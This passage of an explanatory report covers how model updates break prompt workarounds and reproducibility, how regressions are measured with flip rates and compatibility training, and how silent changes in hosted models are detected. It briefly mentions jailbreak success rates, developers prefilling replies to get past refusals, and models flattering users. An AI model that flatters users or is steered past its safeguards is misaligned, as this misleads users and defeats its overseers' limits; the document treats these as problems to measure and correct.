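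### Workarounds that outlive the flaw

Once the provider had made the model less wordy, the furniture shop's request for brevity made the replies too short. Other workarounds for a model's faults can also cause problems after the provider fixes those faults.

Suppose a writing school uses a model to score practice essays from 0 to 10, and its teachers consider 6 good enough. The model scores essays about 1.5 points too high, so the school's software developer sets the pass mark at 7.5. An essay that deserves 6.8 gets 8.3 and passes, as it should. Then the model's provider corrects the inflated scoring. The same essay now gets an accurate 6.8, and the software returns it to the student as a failure. The same happens to every other essay that deserves at least 6 but below 7.5.

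The developer can fix this by moving the pass mark back to 6. But the prompt may also contain a workaround, such as an instruction to be a harsh critic and name at least three faults. The old model softened that into useful feedback. The corrected model may follow it literally and report three faults in an essay that has only one, and lowering the pass mark will not fix that.

The school is invented, but something similar happened at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, Cursor's prompt told the model to "Be THOROUGH when gathering information" and to make sure it had the full picture before replying. Older models needed this instruction. GPT-5 already tended to look things up, and on small tasks the instruction often made it search repeatedly for things it already knew. Cursor softened the wording, and the model then made better decisions about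 when to search.

In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Anthropic reports that for its newer models it removed over 80% of the system prompt in its coding tool, Claude Code, with no measurable loss on coding tests. One old rule told the model to write no comments by default and never more than one short line, because earlier models often wrote incorrect comments. That rule was wrong for complicated code that needed a longer explanation. The new prompt instructs the model to match the comments in the surrounding code.

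Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that emphatic orders to use a tool, written for models that neglected it, can make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use it too often. It also says that instructions against bullet points can remove needed structure from the answers of Claude Fable 5.1, which already uses fewer of them. One reason OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.4* gives for lightly rewriting a prompt is that the old version was making up for a model that followed instructions less well. These examples come from the providers and their customers, so they do not show how common the problem is.

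Some workarounds stop working altogether. Developers used to write the first words of Claude's reply to force a format or get past a needless refusal. Starting with the Claude 4.6 models, requests that do this return an error. Anthropic thinks newer models refuse more appropriately and that developers no longer need the workaround, but a developer who disagrees with a particular refusal can no longer use it to get a response.

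Outdated lines can stay in a prompt for a long time because developers mostly edit prompts for other reasons. In *Prompting in the Wild* (2024), a study of software projects, 59.7% of the code changes that touched a prompt added features, and 18.9% fixed bugs.

### Research that nobody can repeat

A company can usually rewrite its prompt for a new model, but a researcher cannot fix a published finding that way, because the finding was about the old model.

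In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model for writing code that researchers had used in about a hundred papers. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected in AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* that other researchers would be unable to check those results or build on them. They argued that language models had become research infrastructure under private control. OpenAI kept Codex available through a program for researchers, but only for a limited, unspecified period, which Kapoor and Narayanan considered inadequate.

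Dong and colleagues found that by June 2026, 14,723 papers on language processing relied on at least one closed model that its provider had deprecated, or 71.6% of the papers using closed models from the major providers. For 1,348 papers, every such model had been shut down, so nobody can rerun those experiments through an official service. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* reports that 42% of model mentions in such publications were of models that were already retired when the publication came out or were due to retire within two years.

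Model retirement is only one obstacle to reproducing research, and often not the first. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat software engineering studies. Only five of the 69 studies were suitable, and the team could not fully reproduce any of them. Retired models were a problem in at least four studies. But 35 of the 85 articles in the wider sample came without code or data, and keeping the old models online would not have helped with those.

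Xu and Wu released every response from their experiment, so others can rescore the answers without the models. Asking new questions, however, requires the models themselves. This matters particularly for value corrections, because a researcher studying how a flattering model affects people needs access to that model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* argues that closed models are generally unsuitable for science, with some exceptions, and recommends that researchers justify their choice of model.

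### What precautions can prevent

Tests catch failures that someone thought to look for. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends automatic checks of output format, a set of test questions to run after every model update, and a few cases chosen to show whether the model's characteristic behavior has changed. Without these, developers may learn of a change from users' complaints. Tursio built a set of 110 test questions from its customers' real use, including questions that had failed before, but people still had to check whether the questions made sense and provided adequate coverage.

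Conventional software tests expect the same output every time, but a model may answer the same question differently on two tries. Almost any update also changes individual answers. Across the updates that Ma, Yang and Kästner studied, 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong. They suggest testing groups of similar cases, such as toxic posts about politics, and raising an alarm only when a group's score drops past a set limit. Testers also need a way to judge the answers. Verint's best automatic grader accepted an estimated 37.5% of the wrong answers to the company's own questions. The team had people grade a sample and used the grader's error rates to correct the team's estimates.

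Prompts that do not rely on one model's quirks are easier to move to another, but no wording suits every model. A request for brevity that improves one model's answers can make another's too short. Some providers offer a mode that forces output into a given format, which lets software parse it but does not make the content correct.

A fallback model, which takes over when the first one fails, can keep a service running after a shutdown. It doesn't help with a silent change, because no error triggers it. It also needs its own tests, and it may lack information that the first model had. For instance, when a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5, the second model receives the text but not the first model's stored reasoning. In Kim's data, projects that already had a layer of code for switching between models were about as late to migrate as the rest. Kim concludes that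 such a layer makes the repair smaller, but the median repair added 20 lines in projects with the layer and 8 in projects without it, perhaps because more complex projects are more likely to have one. Kim also proposes a simpler safeguard, an automatic check that compares the model names in a program with the providers' retirement dates.

Tests can work against a correction to a model's values. Verint used its outgoing model as the standard for acceptable quality, which is sensible when that model has done the job well. But if a team saved a flattering model's replies as the correct answers, a corrected model's franker replies would fail its tests, and the team might rewrite the prompt to bring the flattery back.

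## Measuring regressions behind a better average score

A new model can score higher than its predecessor on average and still fail at things the old one did well. To find these failures, testers have to give both models the same inputs and compare the answers one by one.

### Negative and positive flips

A *negative flip* is an input that the old model answered correctly and the new model answers wrongly. A *positive flip* is the opposite. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, a study of image classifiers, defined the negative flip rate (NFR) as the number of negative flips divided by the number of all inputs tested. The positive flip rate (PFR) uses the same total. Inputs that both models get right add equally to both accuracy scores, so any difference between the scores comes from the flips:

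$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{old}} = \text{PFR} - \text{NFR}$$

Suppose an update raises accuracy from 85% to 90%, with these results:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 81% | 4% |
| Old model wrong | 9% | 6% |

The gain of 5 points is the 9% of answers the update fixes minus the 4% it breaks. If the service handles a million requests a day, the update fixes 90,000 answers and introduces 40,000 new errors. Nobody could work this out from the two accuracy scores, because the same rise from 85% to 90% could involve no negative flips, or 100,000 a day if all the new model's errors were new.

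Another common measure is the compatibility score, which *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defined as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. In the example it is 81/85, or about 95%. The other 5% or so are the negative flips, this time as a share of the old model's correct answers. Some researchers call this share the negative flip rate, so readers have to check which total a paper uses.

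A regression rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is a share of the older model's correct grades or of all grades. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compares successive models' grades for search results with human grades. With one prompt, it reports a regression rate of 28% from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, described as a share of the older model's correct grades. But accuracy fell from 55.8% to 35.6% on one test set and by a similar amount on the other, so the newer model must have got more than a third of those wrong, and the 28% only makes sense as a share of all grades.

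The same study found a negative flip rate of 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, which are much more closely related. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 produced 6.7% negative flips, while moving back produced 21.8%, because every answer the upgrade had corrected became wrong again.

New errors add up in software that, like Tursio's, calls a model several times for one task. If each of five independent steps has a 4% chance of a new failure, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.96^5$, or about 18.5%. If all five steps used to work, the chance at each step is 4 in 85, and the chance of at least one new failure is about 21%. In practice, one awkward request may cause new failures at several steps, which would lower the overall chance.

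Some flips come only from chance in training. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images, which implies an NFR of about 5.2%. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found similar instability in language models. When they replaced a small version of BERT with a larger one, accuracy at recognizing duplicate questions rose by 0.35 points, but 2.82% of the answers went from right to wrong.

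### People who have learned when to trust a system

A new error does more damage if people have stopped checking for it. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a system that predicts which patients will return to hospital. It is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor does not know this and may act on the wrong predictions.

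To test the idea, the researchers built an online game in which paid workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Workers could also have the answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Marvin started out 80% accurate, so a worker who always accepted its advice would earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin went wrong. It might, for example, fail on every blue square.

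Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group, the update added no new kinds of error. Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for example. These workers earned more than they would have without the update. For another group, Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right, and these workers did worse than if Marvin had never improved. They had to relearn its weaknesses, and their results took a while to stabilize.

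Bansal and colleagues designed the game so that workers could not judge the objects themselves, which isolates the effect but probably exaggerates it. Someone who asks a chat model for a recipe can often tell when the answer is bad. The workers were more like someone who asks about something they can't check.

Bansal and colleagues also defined compatibility for a single user. An update is compatible with that person's expectations if the new model is right in every case where the old model was right and the person trusted it. So the same 4% of flips could leave one user unaffected and mislead another every day. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended this by fitting compatibility to each user's history with the system.

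### Training a new model to keep the old one's correct answers

Ordinary training ignores which answers the previous version got right. When Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, the second version was better at predicting deaths in hospital, but with one type of classifier its compatibility score averaged only 40%. They proposed a second penalty:

$$L_c = L + \lambda_c D$$

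$L$ is the usual penalty for wrong or uncertain predictions. $D$ repeats that penalty only on examples that the old model got right, and $\lambda_c$ sets the weight of this second penalty. Training therefore penalizes a new mistake more than one the old model also made. On the data tested, a moderate weight improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but pushing compatibility further made the predictions worse.

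Yan and colleagues found that extra weight of this kind helped only a little with large image classifiers, so they developed a method called *focal distillation*. They first run the old model on the training images and record its raw score for each category. They then train the new model on the correct labels as usual, with an added penalty for producing scores that differ from the old model's:

$$\text{penalty} = \sum_i \left[\alpha + \beta \cdot \mathbf{1}(\text{old model right on } i)\right] \cdot \text{distance}_i$$

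The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the old model was right about image $i$ and 0 otherwise. With the best settings they report, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, the penalty is six times as heavy on images the old model got right. When they trained the same kind of classifier twice, the penalty reduced the NFR from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Imitating the old model only where it had been right reduced the NFR only to 5.25%.

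They got an even lower rate, 1.70%, by averaging the outputs of 16 classifiers for each version, which cancels out many of the chance differences. But running 16 models for every request is rarely practical.

Xie and colleagues adapted the approach to language tasks. They began with what a developer would ideally want, which is the lowest training loss $L$ for which the negative flip rate stays below a chosen limit $C$:

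$$\min L \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{NFR} \le C$$

Training cannot enforce this directly, because a count of flips does not change smoothly with the weights. Xie and colleagues therefore replaced the count with a training penalty on how far the new model's probabilities were from the old model's, applied only to examples that were negative flips at that point in training. In the move to the larger BERT, the penalty lowered the average NFR over seven tasks from 4.57% to 2.91%.

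Apple's method, presented in *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), also covers models that write text. Companies often specialize a general model for one task with an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and they have to train a new adapter when they move to a new general model. MUSCLE trains that new adapter further on the task's example texts. At each token, training pulls the adapted model's probabilities toward those of the new version before this extra training if the model predicts the token correctly, and toward the old version's if it doesn't. The company does not have to keep the old model running afterward.

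On a multiple-choice test of language understanding, MUSCLE reduced the negative flip rate between Llama 1 and Llama 2 from 10.3% to 6.1%. Accuracy also rose from 72.9% to 79.5%, so some of the reduction may reflect fewer errors overall. The method helped less when the old model was weak. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of a set of math problems, and training its successor to stay compatible lowered the successor's accuracy by 3 points and barely changed the negative flip rate.

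### What newer work adds

When a developer adds categories to an image classifier, the new categories leave less room for the old ones, and the new model misclassifies some images that the old model classified correctly. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reduce these errors by artificially boosting the new categories during training and removing the boost afterward. Because the old categories get no boost, the model learns to separate them more clearly. To protect accuracy on the new categories, the researchers also trained the model to imitate both the old model and an ordinary new classifier. On one image set, the NFR fell from 14.0% to 9.3%, with no increase in the overall error rate.

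Customers who use a provider's model cannot retrain it, but they might be able to catch answers that flip from right to wrong as they happen. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for warning signs of these flips in six updates of open-weight models. No sign worked best in every case. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions, while differences between the old and new models' probabilities were more useful for code and harder math.

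Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they describe in detail showed a clear gain, of 1.8 points. The old model repaired some negative flips, but it also got questions wrong that the new model would have answered correctly. After a value correction, this kind of fallback would also send some requests to a model that still has the flaw.

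### Two lists for a value correction

Training for compatibility assumes that someone knows which of the old answers were right. A math test has an answer key, but a developer correcting flattery first has to decide which of the old replies were wrong.

Without that decision, the training could undo the correction. Focal distillation pulls the new model toward the old one on every example, including those the old model got wrong, and Yan and colleagues found that it worked much less well without this general pull. If the old model flatters users, focal distillation would pull the new one back toward flattery. MUSCLE could do the same. If the example texts contain franker replies that the new model has not yet learned to give, the new model will predict many tokens wrongly, and training will pull it toward the flattering model each time. Echterhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method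 might carry over the old model's biases, but did not test for this.

A developer therefore needs one list of behaviors that should change and another of behaviors that should stay the same. Suppose a company wants to stop its model from flattering users. The first list has 1,000 prompts on which the old model praised weak work or agreed with false claims. The second has 1,000 prompts that the old model handled well, such as messages from grieving users, valid corrections and requests for a strict format. After retraining, the model replies honestly to 700 prompts on the first list and still does well on 920 on the second.

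If the company scored the lists together, it would see a rise from 50% to 81% and might release the model. Separate scores show that the correction failed on 30% of the prompts it was meant to fix and damaged responses to 8% of the prompts it was meant to leave alone. In training, a compatibility penalty should apply only to the second list, and the first list needs examples of the new behavior.

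*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method that makes this kind of separation. It gets a model to decline questions about images that it cannot answer, and it limits how many previously correct answers the model may lose. The researchers set the threshold for declining on a separate group of images. Their problem is simpler than flattery because the only new behavior is declining to answer.

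The lists will always be incomplete because, by Hyrum's law, some users will depend on behaviors that nobody thought to include. People will also disagree about where a behavior belongs. When the model stops praising a weak draft, the developer counts a positive flip, but the writer may have relied on that praise to keep going. Flip rates measure departures from the developer's standard rather than harm.

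### Counting flips in open-ended answers

Most replies to the prompts on these lists have no single correct wording. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that regression tests check for problems such as new factual errors or weakened refusals rather than require identical text. To test a correction for flattery, a tester could check whether the reply mentions costs missing from a business plan, however it phrases the point.

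Another solution is to score the old and new models' replies and count how often the score falls. Echterhoff and colleagues did this with conversation summaries, which they scored by overlap with reference summaries. From Llama 1 to Llama 2, the average score rose from 32.1 to 32.3, but 49% of the summaries scored lower. Readers would not notice many of these drops, so the researchers also measured their average size. A tester could also ignore drops below a set minimum.

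On multiple-choice questions, Echterhoff and colleagues also counted changes from one wrong answer to another. An ordinary flip rate does not count these, but a user who has learned to work around the old mistake may not expect the new one.

Because a chat model's answers vary from one try to the next, some flips are due to chance. If the old model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ and the new one with probability $q$, comparing one answer from each will show a negative flip with probability $p(1-q)$. When both are right 90% of the time, the chance of a negative flip is 9%, even if the model has not changed. Comparing the old model with itself shows how many flips to expect from chance.

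Testers can better distinguish real changes from random variation by asking each question several times. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) borrowed a method that clinical psychologists use to tell whether a patient has really improved. Cacioli asked each model 2,000 exam questions ten times each, then divided the change in the share of correct answers by the change that random variation would typically produce. A change counted as reliable if the result was above 1.96 or below −1.96.

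Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, but 11.0% of the questions reliably improved and 10.3% reliably got worse. Comparing a single answer per question from each model, with randomness turned off, missed 42% of these changes, and 25% of the changes it found were not reliable.

Cacioli's method probably counts some noise as change. It uses one estimate of random variation for all questions, and for the Llama models a difference of two correct answers out of ten counted as a change. But if a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least that much about half the time. Cacioli also shuffled the version labels to see what chance alone would produce. For the Llama models, more questions improved and more got worse than in the shuffled data, but the number that got worse between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 was no higher than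 chance would produce.

Ten answers are also too few to find rare failures. If a corrected model gives dangerous advice in 1% of its answers to some prompt, a tester who samples ten will miss it about 90% of the time. The tester would need about 300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

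## Detecting changes in hosted models

To count flips, a tester needs answers from both the old model and the new one. Users of a hosted model can usually query only the current version, and they may not know whether it has changed. To find out, they have to compare what the model does now with a record of what it did before.

### The 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

By the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had become worse, and OpenAI denied having degraded it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same prompts. The first version of the paper covered math, sensitive questions, writing code and visual puzzles. A revision added four more tasks, including an opinion survey and a medical exam.

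The math task asked whether a number such as 17,077 is prime and told the model to think step by step. In the first version of the paper, all 500 numbers were prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. The revision added 500 numbers that are not prime. On this balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The choice of numbers matters because a model can get a high score without testing any of them. These are the scores of two imaginary models that always give the same answer:

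| Fixed answer | 500 primes | 500 primes and 500 composites |
|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 50% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 50% |

If an update switched a model from always answering "prime" to always answering "not prime", its score on a test set of primes would fall from 100% to 0%, even though neither version could distinguish primes from composites. Its score on a set with equal numbers of each would stay at 50%.

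In June, GPT-4 called about 99% of the numbers composite, which is close to giving that answer every time. In March it did better than it would have by always giving the same answer. If it recognized 97.6% of the primes in the revised test, as it had in the original, then its overall score of 84% means it also got about 70% of the composites right.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied to the first version of the paper. They tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 labeled almost all of them prime, while the June version labeled almost all of them composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing. However, their composites were harder than those Chen and colleagues used, because each was the product of two primes above 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all the composites in a range, many of which are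 even or end in 5, and this probably explains why the March version did so much better on them.

GPT-4's answers also shrank from an average of 638 characters in March to about four in June, usually just "No", despite the instruction to think step by step. That instruction had raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but it made almost no difference in June. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same change in their own test. They argued that even the March version mostly just appeared to do the work, listing possible divisors without trying them.

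### Changed behavior and lost capability

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a model's capabilities, which it acquires in its initial training, and its behavior in response to a particular prompt. Fine-tuning can bring out or suppress a capability. A lower score on one prompt therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost the capability, since a different prompt might bring it out.

In the code test, Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy programming problems, asked for code only, and sent each reply straight to an automatic judge. The share of GPT-4's replies that passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June replies passed, compared with 52% for March. Although the June model wrote better code, software that ran its replies directly would have broken.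 Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a change in behavior can affect users much as a lost capability would.

Some of the other changes were probably deliberate. Of 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer, GPT-4 directly answered 21% in March and 5% in June. With a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions, the rate fell from 78% to 31%. GPT-4 also chose an answer in opinion surveys much less often, and it gave less explanation when it refused sensitive questions. Chen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had strengthened the model's safety measures, in which case part of the drift they measured was a value correction.

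GPT-4 improved on some tasks. Its score in a program that answers questions by searching Wikipedia rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the March version often failed to use the format the program expected. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that some enthusiasts took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less useful. Zou, one of the study's authors, told the magazine it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

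Chen and colleagues also measured how much a model's answers vary when the model hasn't changed, a check that later methods depend on. They gave each version of GPT-3.5 the opinion survey twice. Answers differed between runs 2.8% of the time for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers changed, far more than chance would explain.

### What providers' labels reveal

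Chen and colleagues knew they were comparing two versions because the snapshots had different names. A change is harder to detect when the name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers and found none that let outsiders verify that the model being served is the one evaluated in the published safety tests. None of the seven providers with both an API and a chat app disclosed which snapshot the app was using. Six of the nine had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or that a provider could interpret that way.

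One possible signal is the system fingerprint, a code OpenAI has returned with some API responses to identify the setup that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same request 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names over two months. The most stable, a dated snapshot of GPT-4o, returned 37 different codes, and the alias gpt-4.1 returned 223.

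The code may also change with the hardware or software that runs the model, so these 37 changes do not mean that the snapshot's behavior changed 37 times. Developers can't use a code that changes this often to detect the changes that matter. OpenAI has since deprecated the field, and its newer API does not return it.

### Comparing two sets of replies

The simplest way to look for drift is to send the model the same questions at regular intervals and compare the scores. One public project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Tests that measure only accuracy will miss a change in tone.

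A *two-sample test* compares two sets of replies directly and doesn't need an answer key. Suppose a tester sends a model the same weak business plan 100 times in March and 100 times in June. The model praises the plan in 60 of the March replies and 40 of the June ones. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the tester shuffles all 200 replies, splits them into two piles of 100, and compares the number of replies with praise in each pile. The tester repeats this thousands of times and finds a gap of 20 or more in fewer than 1% of the shuffles. That percentage is the *p-value*. If the tester raises an alarm only when the p-value is below 5%, an unchanged model will cause a false alarm in about one test out of 20.

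Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this idea to whole texts. Their test collects about ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts from the service under test, and the same from a reference. The reference can be a copy of the model that the tester runs, or the same service at an earlier date. The test then measures how similar two replies to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same character. It combines the average similarities into one number, the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

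$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

$\bar{k}_{PP}$ is the average similarity between two reference replies, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ between two replies from the service, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ between one of each. If the same model wrote both sets, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the service has changed, its replies resemble each other more than they resemble the reference, and the result rises. Shuffling the replies gives the p-value, as in the business-plan example.

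In simulations with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting an altered model. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses at which companies serve a particular model) for four of Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than $1 and had a false-alarm rate set at 1%. Eleven endpoints gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Some differed as much as if the company had substituted another model, although the test does not show whether the replies were worse.

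Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on code and asked it to continue Wikipedia passages unrelated to code. After 42 training steps, the test could detect the change more than half the time. This fits the evidence that training affects a model's behavior beyond the task it targets.

A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognize the test prompts and send them to the original model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore describes a test that can use prompts resembling ordinary traffic. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the tester takes one reply per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a copy of the model, then checks where the service's reply ranks by probability among the copy's replies. If the models are the same, all ranks are equally likely. The test requires a copy of the model, so it doesn't work for a closed model such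 as GPT-4o.

### Cheaper monitoring

Before a model picks a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could produce. Some services will return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, which contain much more information than the chosen token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a prompt consisting of the letter "x" and ask for a single token of output. They repeat this over time and compare the average log probability of each token in two periods:

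$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$ in the first and second periods, and $n$ is the number of tokens. Averaging is necessary because the probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, for instance when other users' requests share the same hardware.

The team compared the methods using 290 altered versions of five open-weight models, which they made by fine-tuning the models, adding noise or removing weights. The table shows how well each method distinguished the altered models from the originals, and what a year of hourly checks would cost at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. A detection score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

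| Method | Detection score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The team then watched 189 real endpoints for more than four months. Hourly testing with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 438 false alarms per endpoint each year, so the researchers flagged a change only when $S$ was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models served by various companies and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

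The researchers had no independent record to check the suspected changes against. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The method also has limited reach because only 23% of the endpoints they could contact through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities.

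In a follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes from the output text alone. They look for prompts at which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely next token. Even with randomness turned off, tiny variations in the computation then make the model output sometimes one and sometimes the other. A slight change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model always outputs the same token.

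The researchers find such prompts by sending many very short inputs three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each of five of these prompts, then collect three more per prompt at every later check. The test statistic measures how far each answer's share has moved since the first record. Three answers are so few that, if two tokens are exactly tied, all three will match a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed. Using five prompts helps, and in real monitoring the researchers also counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

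Hourly checks with a detection score of 0.9 would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a larger panel and needs no tailoring to each model. Each check consists of 800 short requests. The system converts the replies into lists of numbers and measures their distance from the first set. It accumulates evidence over repeated checks, so a small change that one check would miss can eventually trigger an alarm. In trials, it detected a new model, a compressed model and new serving software at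 the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a slight reduction in randomness.

On real services, the results depended heavily on the provider. In November 2025, almost every check of DeepInfra's version of the open-weight model Kimi K2 triggered an alarm, while checks of the version served by Moonshot, the model's creator, triggered none. The system also flagged a change at another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model to different hardware.

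### From an alarm to an explanation

The most sensitive methods can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but some changes, such as a hardware change like Parasail's, may never matter to a user. Detection shows that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it will hurt anyone. A user who cares about flattery still needs to test the model with prompts that invite it, and someone has to judge the replies.

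Such tests sometimes find a change in a model's dispositions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same alias. The balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. The 2026 paper also notes that such studies do not state the smallest change they could reliably detect, so a finding of no drift may only mean that the test was too coarse.

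Requesting a fixed snapshot does not guarantee that a model's behavior will stay the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a change in a Claude model whose name Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. In June, the model used its reasoning mode on 59% of tries. When the researchers later tried to recreate the same setup, the model used it every time. One measure of bias halved while a related one stayed the same, so an overall score could have hidden the change.

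Even a large difference in test results may not come from a change in the model. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that an experiment on a GPT-4o snapshot found a strong effect in eight runs in May 2026 and exactly zero in eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation. The statistics rule out chance, but either a changed model or a fault in the test software could produce exactly zero in every run. Repeating the test on a second snapshot, or with a different program, would help distinguish these causes.

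### Faults that users noticed first

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces this unintended change to three bugs in the systems that run Claude.

The first bug appeared on August 5 and sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third could make the software discard the most likely next token.

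Anthropic deployed its first fix on September 2, four weeks after the first bug appeared. The company's tests had not shown the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's traffic change.

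Something similar happened in spring 2026, this time in Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes:

- On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort to make responses faster. It restored the old default on April 7, after users complained that the model seemed less intelligent.
- On March 26, it tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive until a fix on April 10.
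- On April 16, it told the model to keep final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

Only the second change was a bug. The third was meant to make the model less wordy, but it also made the model worse at coding. None of the changes affected the API, so anyone monitoring Claude through the API would not have detected them.

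InfoQ (2026) reported that one user, Stella Laurenzo, had analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that the model had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account describes similar symptoms but does not confirm every claim in the analysis. Logs like these show what happened in real work, but part of a shift can come from a change in the tasks.

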